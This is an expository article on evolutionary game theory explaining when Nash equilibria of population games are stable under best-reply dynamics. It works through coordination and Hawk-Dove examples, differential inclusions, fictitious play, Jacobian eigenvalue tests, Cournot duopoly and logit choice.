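# Stability of Nash equilibria under best-reply dynamics in population games

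## What is a population game, and what does it mean for an equilibrium to be stable?

A population game models strategic behaviour among a very large number of small, anonymous agents. Each agent picks a strategy from a short list, and a strategy's payoff depends only on the shares of agents using each one. A Nash equilibrium is a set of shares at which no agent could get a higher payoff by switching. Many population games have several Nash equilibria, and the definition gives no reason to expect one rather than another. One way to judge between them is to ask which are stable. An equilibrium is stable under a given rule for how agents change strategy over time if the shares return to it after a small displacement. Under best-reply dynamics, one of the oldest such rules, agents switch a few at a time to whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff.

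### Agents, shares and payoffs

In *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sandholm (2015) introduces the subject with the example of commuting. Each driver picks a route to work, and the delay depends on how many others picked the same roads. No single driver noticeably affects the traffic.

A population game has a mass of agents of total size 1 and n strategies. The *state* x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists the share of agents using each strategy, and the shares sum to 1. The payoff to strategy i in state x is Fᵢ(x), which is a continuous function of x. Because each agent is negligible, one who switches from strategy i to strategy j leaves x unchanged and earns Fⱼ(x) instead of Fᵢ(x).

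The payoff functions can have any continuous shape. On a road, for example, delay hardly changes until the road fills up, then climbs steeply. Most of the literature deals with a simpler case, random matching, in which agents meet in pairs to play an ordinary two-player game. If Aᵢⱼ is the payoff to strategy i against strategy j, the expected payoff to strategy i is the sum of Aᵢⱼxⱼ over all j, which is linear in the shares xⱼ.

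Random matching can take place within one population or between two, and the same mixture of strategies can be stable in one setting and unstable in the other. Pedestrians who keep left or right as they pass each other on a narrow pavement form a single population. They meet members of their own group, so those who change sides alter that group's payoffs. Buyers and sellers form two populations, because a buyer meets only sellers. If each population has two strategies, the state is a point (x, y) in the unit square, where x is the share of population 1 using its first strategy and y is the corresponding share of population 2. Payoffs in population 1 depend only on y, and payoffs in population 2 only on x. A change in x therefore affects the payoffs of population 1 only if population 2 reacts to it.

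### Nash equilibrium in shares

A state is a Nash equilibrium if every strategy in use has the highest available payoff, that is, if xᵢ > 0 implies Fᵢ(x) ≥ Fⱼ(x) for every j. All strategies in use therefore have the same payoff, and unused strategies have that payoff or less. With two populations, the condition applies to each separately.

Every population game has at least one Nash equilibrium. Sandholm proves this with a fixed-point theorem but is wary of relying on the result. In several classes of game where simple adjustment leads agents to equilibrium, elementary methods are enough to prove that an equilibrium exists. Sandholm finds the assumption that agents play an equilibrium least convincing in games where the proof needs a fixed-point theorem.

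The simplest game with more than one equilibrium pays each agent 1 for matching the other's choice and 0 otherwise. In a single population with share x on the first strategy, that strategy earns x and the second earns 1 − x. There are three equilibria:

- x = 1, where everyone uses the first strategy and earns 1;
- x = 0, where everyone uses the second and earns 1;
- x = 1/2, where both strategies earn 1/2.

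No other state is an equilibrium. At x = 0.7, for example, users of the second strategy earn 0.3 and could earn 0.7 by switching. When two populations play the game against each other, the equilibria are the corresponding points (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1/2, 1/2).

The two uniform equilibria are *strict*, meaning that every agent is using their only best reply. The equilibrium at one half is *mixed*, meaning that a population divides between equally good strategies. No individual has to randomise, since half the agents can always use one strategy and half the other.

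### Nash's mass-action interpretation

John Nash proposed this interpretation of mixed strategies in his 1950 Princeton doctoral thesis. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) reproduces the passage. The thesis gives two interpretations of equilibrium. In the one that became standard, rational players know the whole structure of a game, play it once and deduce what to do. In the other, which Nash called the mass-action interpretation, participants need not have "the ability and inclination to go through any complex reasoning processes."

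In Nash's argument, each position in the game has its own population of participants, and each playing of the game brings together one random member of each population. He assumes that each population uses each of its strategies with a stable average frequency. Members of different populations do not collaborate, so the probability of any combination of strategies is the product of the separate frequencies, as if one player in each position were randomising independently. Participants learn from experience how much each of their own strategies earns against those frequencies, and then use only the best ones. Every strategy that appears with positive frequency is therefore optimal, which is the condition for an equilibrium.

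Neither interpretation appeared in the article that Nash published from the thesis in 1951. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, suspects the editors wanted to save space. Biologists later arrived at the population view on their own. Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, recalls the surprise when a historian drew attention to Nash's version in 1994.

Nash assumed stable frequencies and showed that they must form an equilibrium. He did not show in this passage that frequencies would settle down, or which equilibrium they would reach if there were three. Streb separates the question of which point is the equilibrium from the question of how players get there. The second is much harder, and Streb thinks it still lacks a full answer.

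### Why an equilibrium need not last

The problem is most obvious in mixed equilibria. In the seminar of Kuhn and colleagues, John Harsanyi pointed out that each player in a mixed equilibrium has infinitely many other best replies, and called such equilibria potentially unstable. In the coordination game at x = 1/2, an agent loses nothing by switching, so no incentive stops the share from drifting to 0.51. The first strategy then earns 0.51 and the second 0.49, so agents have a reason to switch to the first, and the difference in payoffs grows as they do.

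Indifference alone doesn't make an equilibrium unstable, though. In Sandholm's version of the Hawk-Dove game, a standard model of conflict over a resource, a Hawk earns 2 against a Dove and −1 against another Hawk. A Dove earns 1 against a Dove and 0 against a Hawk. If the share of Hawks is x, Hawks earn 2 − 3x and Doves earn 1 − x. These are equal at x = 1/2, so this game also has a mixed equilibrium at one half where every agent is indifferent. But at x = 0.51 Hawks earn 0.47 and Doves earn 0.49, so Hawks have a reason to switch, and their switching brings the share back down.

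The two games differ in their payoffs at nearby states, which the definition of equilibrium leaves out. Milchtaich (2023), in *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games*, compares the unstable case to an object perched on top of a rock. No net force acts on the object, so it is in equilibrium, but if it is displaced slightly, the forces at its new position move it further away.

Harsanyi showed that almost any Nash equilibrium is also a strict equilibrium of a suitably chosen game in which payoffs fluctuate randomly. Each agent then strictly prefers the strategy they choose, and the mixture arises because payoffs differ between agents. This answers the objection that agents have no motive to play a mixed equilibrium, but the population can still drift away from the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game. If the fluctuations are small, then at x = 0.51 well over 51% of agents find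 the first strategy better, and the share playing it keeps rising.

The same contrast appears when the populations in Nash's story are finite. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011) proves that some equilibria then have no mass-action counterpart. In games with two players and two strategies, a mixed equilibrium has one exactly when it is neutrally stable in the evolutionary sense, which means roughly that a small group trying something else never earns more than the rest. For example, suppose ten agents play the coordination game, with five using each strategy. An agent using the first strategy faces four others who use it and five who don't, so it earns 4/9 on average but could earn 5/9 by switching, and the even split is no longer an equilibrium. In Hawk-Dove with five of each, a Hawk earns 6/9 and would get 5/9 as a Dove, while a Dove earns 4/9 and would get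 3/9 as a Hawk, so no agent gains by switching.

These comparisons use only the agents' incentives. Milchtaich calls this static stability and distinguishes it from dynamic stability, which also depends on a law of motion that the analyst must add to the game. The law of motion hardly matters in a single population with two strategies, because the share playing each strategy can only rise or fall, and incentives determine which. It matters a lot once there are three strategies, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the best replies form a cycle. Sandholm notes that whether the population reaches equilibrium in that game depends on how agents revise their choices. A claim that an equilibrium is dynamically stable therefore has to specify the dynamics.

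### Kinds of stability

A law of motion determines one or more paths from every starting state, and the following terms describe how those paths behave.

A **rest point** is a state from which the dynamics need not move. Under best-reply dynamics, the rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria, so the coordination game has three. Other rules can have more rest points. For example, if agents only copy strategies they see in use, a population in which everyone uses the same strategy will not change, even if that state is not a Nash equilibrium.

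A rest point is **Lyapunov stable** if, for every positive distance d, paths that start close enough to it stay within d of it. The paths need not converge to it. For example, in Rock-Paper-Scissors under the replicator dynamics, a biological rule by which strategies with above-average payoffs gain share, paths that start near the even three-way split circle it forever.

A rest point is **asymptotically stable** if it is Lyapunov stable and all paths that start near it converge to it. Under best-reply dynamics, the state x = 1 in the coordination game is an example. If 5% of agents switch to the second strategy, the first still earns 0.95 and the second only 0.05, so those agents switch back as they revise. The definition requires Lyapunov stability as well as convergence because a path could otherwise start near the rest point and move far away before converging to it.

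Asymptotic stability is **local** when it covers only starting states near the rest point, and **global** when it covers every starting state. The coordination game's strict equilibria are only locally stable, because if a disturbance moves x from 1 to below 1/2, x then goes to 0. The even split in Hawk-Dove is globally stable under best-reply dynamics. This follows from a theorem Hofbauer proves for a class of games.

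The **basin of attraction** of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which paths converge to it. In the coordination game, the basin of x = 1 is every state above one half. Basins can differ in size. In a version from Sandholm, matching on the second strategy gives a payoff of 2 instead of 1, which moves the mixed equilibrium to x = 2/3. Everyone ends up on the first strategy only if more than two thirds start there.

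*Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* notes that, for a wide class of dynamics, a Lyapunov stable state must be a Nash equilibrium. In the 1994 seminar, Jörgen Weibull explained why this holds for rules based on copying. A small disturbance can bring in a few agents who use a strategy nobody was using. If that strategy earns more than the average, its share grows and the population moves away from the original state. But a Nash equilibrium need not be stable, as the mixture in the coordination game shows.

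### What eigenvalues measure

Calculus usually makes it unnecessary to follow every path near a rest point. Take one population with two strategies, and let u be the gap between the current share playing the first strategy and its value at the rest point. If the speed of adjustment varies smoothly with the state, then very near the rest point it is roughly cu, where c is the derivative of the speed there. If c is −1, the gap shrinks to about 37% of its size in each unit of time, and if c is +1, it grows by a factor of about 2.7.

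With two populations there are two gaps, u in x and v in y, and each can affect the speed of both. That makes four derivatives. Arranged in a square they form a matrix, the *Jacobian of the dynamics*. Suppose that near some rest point

du/dt = −u + 2v

dv/dt = 2u − v.

If both gaps are 0.01, both speeds are +0.01, so the disturbance keeps its direction and grows at rate 1. If the gaps are 0.01 and −0.01, the speeds are −0.03 and +0.03, so the disturbance shrinks at rate 3. The growth rates, 1 and −3, are the *eigenvalues* of the matrix. Almost any disturbance is a mix of the two patterns, and the growing part eventually outgrows the shrinking part however small it is at first, so the rest point is unstable.

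If the second equation is instead dv/dt = −2u − v, the eigenvalues become the complex numbers −1 + 2i and −1 − 2i. The real part, −1, gives the rate at which a disturbance shrinks, and the 2 gives the speed at which it rotates, so the path spirals inwards and no disturbance keeps its direction. Whether the eigenvalues are real or complex, the rest point is asymptotically stable if all their real parts are negative and unstable if any is positive.

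When the largest real part is exactly zero, the eigenvalues do not determine whether the equilibrium is stable. For example, du/dt = −u³ and du/dt = u³ both have derivative zero at u = 0, but paths return to zero under the first and leave it under the second. Eigenvalues also describe only local behavior, so they do not show how large a basin of attraction is. Finally, the test requires derivatives to exist. At the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, the exact best reply jumps from one strategy to the other as the share crosses one half, so the test applies there only after some smoothing of the agents' choices.

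## How does the best-reply adjustment process work?

Under best-reply dynamics, each agent occasionally gets a chance to revise its strategy. With very many agents, these revisions add up to a steady flow, and a short calculation gives its direction and speed.

### From individual revisions to an equation

Take one population in state x, and suppose that a fraction h of its agents revise during a short interval of length h. The revising agents are a random sample, so the agents who keep their strategies still use them in the proportions x. Let b be the state in which everyone uses the best reply to x. At the end of the interval the state is

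x(t + h) = (1 − h)x(t) + hb.

Hofbauer, in *Game Dynamics*, starts from this step and lets h shrink to zero. Subtracting x(t) from both sides and dividing by h gives

dx/dt = b − x.

The state moves straight toward the best reply b, at a speed equal to its distance from b. The unit of time is the average wait between one agent's revisions. In the coordination game, suppose 60% of agents use the first strategy. That strategy is the best reply, so b = 1, and the share using it rises at a rate of 0.4 because 40% of the agents who revise switch to it, while the other 60% already use it.

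Two populations need two equations:

dx/dt = b₁ − x

dy/dt = b₂ − y

Here b₁ is population 1's best reply to y, and b₂ is population 2's best reply to x.

Every revising agent chooses the best reply regardless of the size of its payoff advantage, so an advantage of 0.02 has the same effect as one of 0.9. Roth and Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Approximations with Constant Step Size and Differential Inclusions*, describe a variant, the tempered best response dynamics, in which agents are less likely to switch when their current payoff is close to the best one.

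### Gilboa and Matsui's premises

Gilboa and Matsui (1991), in *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, introduced the process in its population form and gave four premises for it. Agents are small and anonymous, so they need not worry that changing strategy will provoke retaliation. Behaviour changes gradually, because in a short time only a few people notice the current pattern and respond to it. Agents are also myopic, choosing a best reply to present behaviour without forecasting how it will change. Finally, they cannot tell the exact state of their society, however much information they gather.

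Such an agent is modeled on the price-taker of economic theory. A buyer in a large market needs to know the prices but not the structure of the whole economy, and cannot move the prices alone. Likewise, an agent in a population game needs to know only each strategy's current payoff, and cannot change those payoffs alone.

The equation above uses the first three premises but not the fourth, since its agents respond to the exact state. Gilboa and Matsui kept the fourth premise by letting revising agents respond to any state within a small distance of the true one, and then letting that distance go to zero. They call a state socially stable if the population cannot get from it to any other state in this way. They also define cyclically stable sets, for populations that never settle at one state. Every strict equilibrium is socially stable, because a small enough error never changes the best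 reply. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game is not, because at one half the slightest error can make either strategy look better.

### What happens at a tie

The equation uses a best reply b, but some states have more than one. In the coordination game, b is 1 when x is above one half and 0 when x is below it. When x is exactly one half, the two strategies earn the same payoff, so revising agents can split between them in any proportion. Then b can be any number from 0 to 1, and dx/dt can be any number from −1/2 to 1/2.

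An ordinary differential equation assigns one velocity to each state. Best-reply dynamics assign a set of permitted velocities, which usually has just one member but has many at a tie. Mathematicians call such a rule a *differential inclusion* and write it as

dx/dt ∈ BR(x) − x,

where BR(x) is the set of all best replies to x, mixtures included. A path solves the inclusion if it is continuous, with bounded speed, and its velocity belongs to the permitted set at almost every moment. The word "almost" allows for the instants when a path turns a corner.

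*Lecture Notes on Set-Valued Dynamical Systems* (Oyama, 2014) gives conditions under which at least one path starts from each state. BR(x) must never be empty, it must contain every mixture of its members, and any reply that is best at states arbitrarily close to x must also be best at x. Any game with continuous payoffs satisfies these conditions.

Although each agent picks a single strategy, the process must allow revising agents to split between best replies, because otherwise there may be no path from some states. In Hawk-Dove, Dove is the best reply when more than half the agents are Hawks, and Hawk is the best reply when fewer than half are. Suppose all revising agents had to make the same choice at the even split. The share of Hawks could not stay at one half, because its velocity would have to be −1/2 or 1/2. It could not rise, because it must fall whenever it is above one half, and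 it could not fall, because it must rise whenever it is below one half. No path could therefore start at the even split. If half the revising agents can choose Hawk and half Dove, the population stays there.

### Straight lines and corners

While the best reply stays the same, the equation has an exact solution, which Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, write as

x(t) = (1 − e⁻ᵗ)b + e⁻ᵗx(0).

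The population moves in a straight line from its starting state to b. The factor e⁻ᵗ is the share of agents who have not yet had a chance to revise. In the coordination game, a population that starts at 0.6 reaches about 0.85 after one unit of time, 0.95 after two and 0.98 after three. It slows down because fewer and fewer of the revising agents have anything to change, and it never quite reaches 1.

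A path turns when it crosses into a region with a different best reply. Suppose two populations play the coordination game from the state (0.8, 0.4), where 80% of population 1 and 40% of population 2 use the first strategy. Revising agents in population 1 choose the second strategy because most of population 2 uses it, while those in population 2 choose the first because most of population 1 uses it. The state therefore moves toward (0, 1). After about 0.18 units of time it reaches (2/3, 1/2). From then on the first strategy has a majority in both populations, so the path turns toward (1, 1).

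At the turning point, population 1 is indifferent between its strategies. This creates no ambiguity because y is rising at rate 1/2 whatever population 1 does, so the tie lasts only an instant.

Paths can also end at a tie, where both strategies are best replies. In Hawk-Dove, a population that starts with 90% Hawks moves toward all Doves, reaches 50% Hawks after about 0.59 units of time, and stays there. The process therefore reaches this mixed equilibrium in finite time, whereas it only approaches the strict equilibria of the coordination game.

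To continue a path from a tie, Hofbauer and Sigmund consider the smaller game that contains only the tied strategies. This game has at least one Nash equilibrium. If payoffs are linear in the shares, the population can move toward that equilibrium, which will remain a best reply for at least a short time. Repeating this step gives a path of straight segments from any starting state. For all but exceptional games with linear payoffs, essentially every path has this form.

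### Why the rest points are the Nash equilibria

A population can stay at x only if zero is one of the permitted velocities there, which means that x belongs to BR(x), or is a best reply to itself. This happens exactly when every strategy in use at x earns the highest available payoff, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The same argument applies to two populations, with x a best reply to y and y a best reply to x.

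Hofbauer interprets Nash's mass-action passage in terms of best-reply dynamics, with equilibria as the stationary points. The stationary points are exactly the Nash equilibria because revising agents, unlike agents who only copy others, can switch to a strategy that nobody is using.

Sorin (2011), in *On Some Global and Unilateral Adaptive Dynamics*, proves that if a path converges to a single state, that state is a Nash equilibrium. Any other state is some distance from its best replies, and nearby states are a similar distance from theirs. A path near such a state would therefore keep moving at a speed well above zero and could not settle there. This result does not show that paths converge.

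### Several paths from one state

A rest point is a state from which the population *need not* move, and the coordination game shows why the definition has that wording. From x = 1/2 the population can do any of the following:

- stay at one half forever;
- leave upwards at once, along x(t) = 1 − ½e⁻ᵗ;
- leave downwards at once, along x(t) = ½e⁻ᵗ;
- stay for any length of time and then leave in either direction.

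At one half, the permitted velocities include 0, 1/2 and −1/2, so the population can stay there or leave in either direction. Once it leaves, the best reply keeps it moving the same way. The population can wait any length of time before leaving, so infinitely many paths satisfy the inclusion.

The population can leave the equilibrium without any disturbance, unlike the object balanced on a rock, which stays balanced if nothing touches it. Starting just above one half, the population reaches 0.75 in at most 0.69 units of time, no matter how small the initial displacement. Under a smooth equation, a smaller displacement would take longer to grow that large.

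A definition of stability therefore has to specify which paths it covers. Oyama applies the usual conditions to *every* path from nearby states. If only *some* path had to stay nearby, the state one half would count as stable, because one path from it never moves. Under Oyama's definition, no path that starts at a stable state may leave it. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game is unstable because some paths that start there leave.

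In Zeeman's game, a three-strategy example that Roth and Sandholm discuss, most starting states have a single path, which leads to everyone using the first strategy. The even three-way split is also a Nash equilibrium. From there, the population can stay, move towards everyone using the first strategy, or follow a line of states where best replies tie towards another mixed equilibrium. If it leaves that line partway, it may return to the three-way split, where the same paths are open again, so it could leave and return indefinitely.

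Ties do not always allow more than one path. Agents at the even split in Hawk-Dove are as indifferent as those in the coordination game, but the only path from there is to stay. Hofbauer notes that paths are unique from every state in a class of games that includes Hawk-Dove. Smoothed best-reply dynamics, in which noise turns the jump in behaviour into a gradual change, have a unique path from each state in every game.

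### Fictitious play

The same equation describes an older process, *fictitious play*, which George W. Brown devised around 1950 to compute equilibrium strategies in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Two players play the same game repeatedly. Before each round, each player works out how often the opponent has used each strategy so far, then plays a best reply to those frequencies.

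Sorin shows how the two processes are related. Let Xₙ be the share of the first n rounds in which player 1 used the first strategy, and let b be 1 if player 1 uses it in the next round and 0 if not. The new average is (nXₙ + b)/(n + 1), so the change is

Xₙ₊₁ − Xₙ = (b − Xₙ)/(n + 1).

The average moves towards the best reply, as the state does in a population, but the steps get smaller because one more round makes less difference to a long record. In continuous time the equation becomes dX/dt = (b − X)/t. Now measure time by s = log t instead. Since dt/ds = t, the factor 1/t cancels, leaving

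dX/ds = b − X,

which is the equation for best-reply dynamics. On the new clock, rounds 10 to 20 take as long as rounds 1,000 to 2,000. The paths have the same shape and the same destinations as before, and only the speed differs. Hofbauer and Sigmund also give fictitious play a population reading, in which one newcomer arrives at each step, adopts a best reply to the current state and keeps it for good.

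The same mathematics applies, but X describes the players' past play, while x describes a population's current play. Suppose two players of the coordination game start with different strategies and happen to choose different strategies again whenever their records leave them indifferent. Both then switch in every round and never match. Each player's average tends to one half, as in the mixed equilibrium, but they earn nothing. In two large populations at (1/2, 1/2), random pairs would match half the time and earn 1/2 on average.

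### Large but finite populations

Real populations are finite and their revisions are partly random, so the equation only approximates their behavior. In the coordination game, suppose 10,000 agents start with 60% on the first strategy, and each revises at random moments, once per unit of time on average. The equation predicts a share of 0.853 on the first strategy after one unit. The actual share depends on how many of the 4,000 agents on the second strategy have revised by then, and its standard deviation is about 0.003. With only 100 agents, the standard deviation would be about 0.03.

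For smooth dynamics, *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* gives a general bound. One agent at a time gets a chance to revise, so each revision changes a share by at most 1/N in a population of size N. Over a fixed span of time, the probability that any share strays from the predicted path by d or more is at most

2m·exp(−cd²N)

once N is large enough. Here m is the number of shares that can vary independently, and c is a positive constant that does not depend on N. The risk of a given error thus falls exponentially as the population grows.

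The proof requires that a small change in the state never causes a jump in the velocity. Exact best replies violate this at every tie where the best reply changes, so the theorem does not cover them. Roth and Sandholm extended the approximation to differential inclusions, proving that over any fixed span of time, the probability that a finite population stays close to *some* solution approaches 1 as the population grows. They could not use the standard method, which relies on a limit to how fast neighbouring paths can separate, because two paths under best-reply dynamics can start at the same state and move in opposite directions.

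Their theorem does not determine which solution the population will follow, but the details of how agents revise their strategies often do. In the coordination game starting from one half, an odd number of agents cannot split evenly, so only the paths that leave at once are relevant. With an even number, the population stays at one half forever if indifferent agents never switch. If they sometimes switch, and their choices depend only on the current state, a large population leaves almost immediately. The paths that wait and then leave are relevant only if behaviour also depends on the past.

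Even the population that stays put does so only if the payoffs ignore the fact that agents cannot meet themselves. In the earlier example, this fact gave the ten agents a reason to leave an even split. Roth and Sandholm point out that once the payoffs account for it, the only possible paths are those that leave immediately.

The approximation also depends on revisions being spread out in time. Suppose 10% of agents revise simultaneously in each period of a Hawk-Dove game, and 55% are Hawks. All the revising agents choose Dove, so the share of Hawks falls to 49.5%. In the next period they all choose Hawk, and it rises to 54.55%. The share keeps crossing one half, where the continuous process would have stopped. Hofbauer reports a similar effect in the standard Rock-Paper-Scissors game. The continuous process converges to the even three-way split, but with steps of a fixed size the population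 moves away from that point into a surrounding ring, which can contain many different cycles. The ring shrinks towards the even split as the steps get smaller, though its outer edge shrinks only in proportion to the square root of the step size.

Fictitious play avoids this problem because its steps shrink automatically. But in a population, the modeler has to argue that only a tiny fraction of agents revise at once, and Sorin calls the move to infinitely small steps delicate to justify.

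### Should agents learn to forecast?

The assumption of myopia is the easiest to criticize, because people who revise repeatedly will notice that payoffs change between revisions and should learn to allow for it.

In a repeated game between two players, myopic play can severely reduce a player's payoff. Sorin gives an example in which a player earns √2 if both choose the first strategy, 1 if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. Under fictitious play this player is never indifferent, because the opponent's past frequencies are always rational numbers and a tie would require an irrational one. Each move is therefore predictable, and an opponent could mismatch it every time and hold the player to zero. By randomising, the player could guarantee an average payoff of about 0.59.

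In a large, anonymous population, no agent meets the same opponent often enough to exploit them, and predicting one opponent's next move doesn't help an agent who will meet someone else. But payoffs can still change while an agent waits for the next chance to revise its strategy. The average wait is one unit of time, during which the state can move a long way.

When agents act on forecasts of future play, a population can abandon a strict equilibrium that is asymptotically stable under best-reply dynamics. In the coordination game where matching on the first strategy pays 1 and matching on the second pays 2, everyone using the first strategy is a strict equilibrium. Suppose the population starts there, but all agents come to expect that everyone who revises from now on will choose the second strategy. If they discount future payoffs at rate r, an agent revising now expects a discounted average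 payoff until the next revision of (1 + r)/(2 + r) from the first strategy and 2/(2 + r) from the second. When r is less than 1, the second is better, so everyone who revises switches and the forecast comes true. When r is greater than 1, agents give enough weight to the near future to stay with the first strategy, and the forecast fails.

The objection is right that patient, forward-looking agents can behave differently, but the collapse also requires them to share a forecast. An agent who expects the others to stay should stay too, since switching alone earns nothing. Payoffs do not determine which forecast agents hold, and their experience of this equilibrium gives them no reason to expect a mass exit. If a few agents stray from it, those who revise go back, and the strategy that is best now is still best later. Someone who extrapolated from past behaviour would therefore make the same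 choice as someone who never thought ahead. Hofbauer and Sigmund have the opposite doubt, suspecting that even best-reply dynamics require more reasoning than most individuals can manage.

This defence of assuming myopia is much weaker when the best reply keeps changing. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a population that has mostly chosen Rock will soon shift towards Paper, and an agent who has seen this happen several times has good reason to choose Scissors early. Gilboa and Matsui identify the possibility of cycles as the important consequence of assuming myopia. Predictions of endless cycling therefore depend on this assumption far more than does the prediction that a population will return to a strict equilibrium after a small disturbance.

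## How does the Jacobian test work with two populations?

When two populations respond to each other, a disturbance in one changes behaviour in the other, which in turn affects the first. If the disturbance comes back smaller than it started, the equilibrium is stable. The Jacobian of the dynamics expresses this condition precisely, provided agents' choices vary smoothly with the state.

### One population

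Let B(x) be the share of revising agents who choose the first strategy when the population is in state x. An exact best reply jumps between 0 and 1 at a tie. Assume instead that B, the *best-reply function*, changes gradually and has a slope at every point. Then

dx/dt = B(x) − x,

and the population rests where B(x) = x. On a graph, these are the points where the curve of B crosses the 45-degree line.

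Now move the share a small distance u above a rest point where B has slope k. The share of revising agents who choose the first strategy rises by about ku, so

du/dt = (k − 1)u.

If the slope k is 0.6, a displacement of 0.01 raises the target by only 0.006, so the population moves back toward the rest point. If k is 1.5, the target rises by 0.015, which is more than the displacement, so the population moves further away. The rest point is therefore stable if k is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. It is stable for any negative k, however steep the slope, because the target then moves to the opposite side of the rest point and the population moves back toward it.

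*Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2007) gives the same condition for symmetric games in which two players each choose a number. In that paper, an equilibrium strategy is statically stable if it earns more than any nearby alternative against an opponent who is equally likely to play the equilibrium strategy or the alternative. Apart from borderline cases, this holds exactly when the best-reply curve has a slope below 1 at the equilibrium.

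### Two populations

With two populations, each best-reply function depends on the other population's state:

dx/dt = B₁(y) − x

dy/dt = B₂(x) − y

Let b be the slope of B₁ at a rest point and c the slope of B₂. If u and v are small gaps in x and y, then near the rest point

du/dt = −u + bv

dv/dt = cu − v.

The Jacobian of the dynamics therefore has rows (−1, b) and (c, −1). The diagonal entries are −1 because agents in each population revise at rate 1, which removes that population's own gap. The slopes b and c measure how strongly each population responds to the other.

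Two numbers calculated from the matrix give the eigenvalues. The *trace*, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Here it is −2. The *determinant* equals their product, and here it is (−1)(−1) − bc = 1 − bc. An eigenvalue λ therefore satisfies

λ² + 2λ + 1 − bc = 0,

or (λ + 1)² = bc, which gives

λ = −1 ± √(bc).

If bc lies between 0 and 1, its square root is less than 1 and both eigenvalues are negative. If bc is above 1, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative. If bc is negative, the square root is imaginary, both eigenvalues have real part −1, and disturbances spiral inwards. The equilibrium is therefore stable if the product of the slopes, bc, is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1.

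The product bc measures the feedback between the two populations. If y rises by 0.01, population 1's target moves by 0.01b. If population 1 went all the way to that target, population 2's target would move by 0.01bc. A very steep response in one population therefore does not destabilize the equilibrium if the other population hardly reacts. For example, slopes of 5 and 0.1 have a product of 0.5, which is below 1.

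When the product is exactly 1, the eigenvalues are 0 and −2. Stability then depends on how the best-reply functions curve, which their slopes at the equilibrium do not determine.

### Two crossing curves and Cournot's duopoly

On a graph with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, population 2's curve, y = B₂(x), has slope c, and population 1's curve, x = B₁(y), has slope 1/b. If b and c have the same sign, bc < 1 means that 1/b is larger than c in absolute value, so the equilibrium is stable if population 1's curve is steeper where the two cross. If one curve rises and the other falls, bc is negative, so the equilibrium is stable whichever curve is steeper.

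This analysis comes from Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 studied two firms choosing how much to produce. The glossary entry *Cournot Learning* (2005) describes his process, in which the firms take turns choosing the output that is best against their rival's latest output.

Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. A firm whose rival produces q earns the most by producing (1 − q)/2, so both best-reply curves have slope −1/2, and they cross where each firm produces 1/3. The product of the slopes is 1/4. If the firms adjust their outputs gradually towards their best replies, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are −1/2 and −3/2. Both are negative, so the equilibrium is stable.

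The equilibrium is also stable when the firms take turns. If firm 1 starts at 0.5, firm 2 replies with 0.25, then firm 1 with 0.375 and firm 2 with 0.3125. Each time firm 1 moves, its distance from 1/3 falls to a quarter of what it was.

Milchtaich shows how to get the slopes directly from the payoffs. A player's slope is the effect of the other's action on the player's marginal payoff, divided by the rate at which that marginal payoff falls as the player's own action rises. In the duopoly, one more unit from the rival lowers a firm's marginal revenue by 1, and one more unit of its own lowers it by 2, so the slope is −1/2.

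### Logit choice in the coordination game

In a game with two strategies, the most common smooth best-reply function is the *logit* rule, under which the probability of choosing a strategy rises smoothly with its payoff advantage. In the coordination game, the first strategy's advantage is y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1. The logit rule is then

B(y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(2y − 1)/ε)).

The *noise level* ε sets how far choices depart from exact best replies. If 60% of the other population uses the first strategy, 69% of revising agents choose it at ε = 0.25, and 98% at ε = 0.05.

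Both populations use the same function, whose slope is 2B(y)(1 − B(y))/ε. At the midpoint (1/2, 1/2), B = 1/2, so the slope is 1/(2ε) and the product of the two slopes is 1/(4ε²). The midpoint is stable when this product is below 1, which happens when ε, the noise level in choices, is above 0.5. It loses its stability when ε falls below 0.5.

| Noise level ε | Slope at the midpoint | Eigenvalues at the midpoint | Other rest points (x = y) |
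|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 and −1.5 | none |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 and −2 | none |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.25 and −2.25 | 0.855 and 0.145 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 and −3 | 0.979 and 0.021 |

At ε = 0.25, almost any disturbance eventually grows, and the populations end up near 0.979 or 0.021. At these two states the slope is only about 0.17, so the eigenvalues are about −0.83 and −1.17, and both states are stable. About 2% of agents in each population use the minority strategy.

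At ε = 0.5, the eigenvalues do not determine whether the midpoint is stable. It is stable, but only weakly. If both populations are a distance w from it, the gap shrinks at a speed of roughly (4/3)w³. The shares take about 450 units of time to go from 0.55 to 0.525, compared with about 1.4 units at ε = 1.

The Jacobian test covers only small disturbances, but Wang (2026) proves a stronger result in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*. If payoffs are linear in the shares and noise is high enough, there is a single rest point and every path converges to it. The noise must exceed half the largest factor by which the payoff matrix can magnify a change in the shares. Earlier proofs required twice as much noise because they overestimated the logit response's maximum sensitivity by a factor of two. In the coordination game the largest factor is 1, so the threshold is 0.5, the same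 noise level at which the midpoint loses its stability. The result holds for any number of populations, so above 0.5 both populations converge to the midpoint from every starting state.

The new equilibria split off from the midpoint only because the two ways of matching have equal payoffs. Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, count the rest points for every game with two strategies in one population. An unequal coordination game has one rest point when noise is high, two at a critical noise level and three below it. If the payoff for matching on the second strategy is 2 instead of 1, the critical level is about 0.32. At that level, a new rest point appears at x = 0.88, far from the existing one near 0, and splits into a stable and an unstable state as noise falls further. The old rest point stays stable throughout. Hawk-Dove and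 other games where agents prefer to differ have only one rest point at every noise level.

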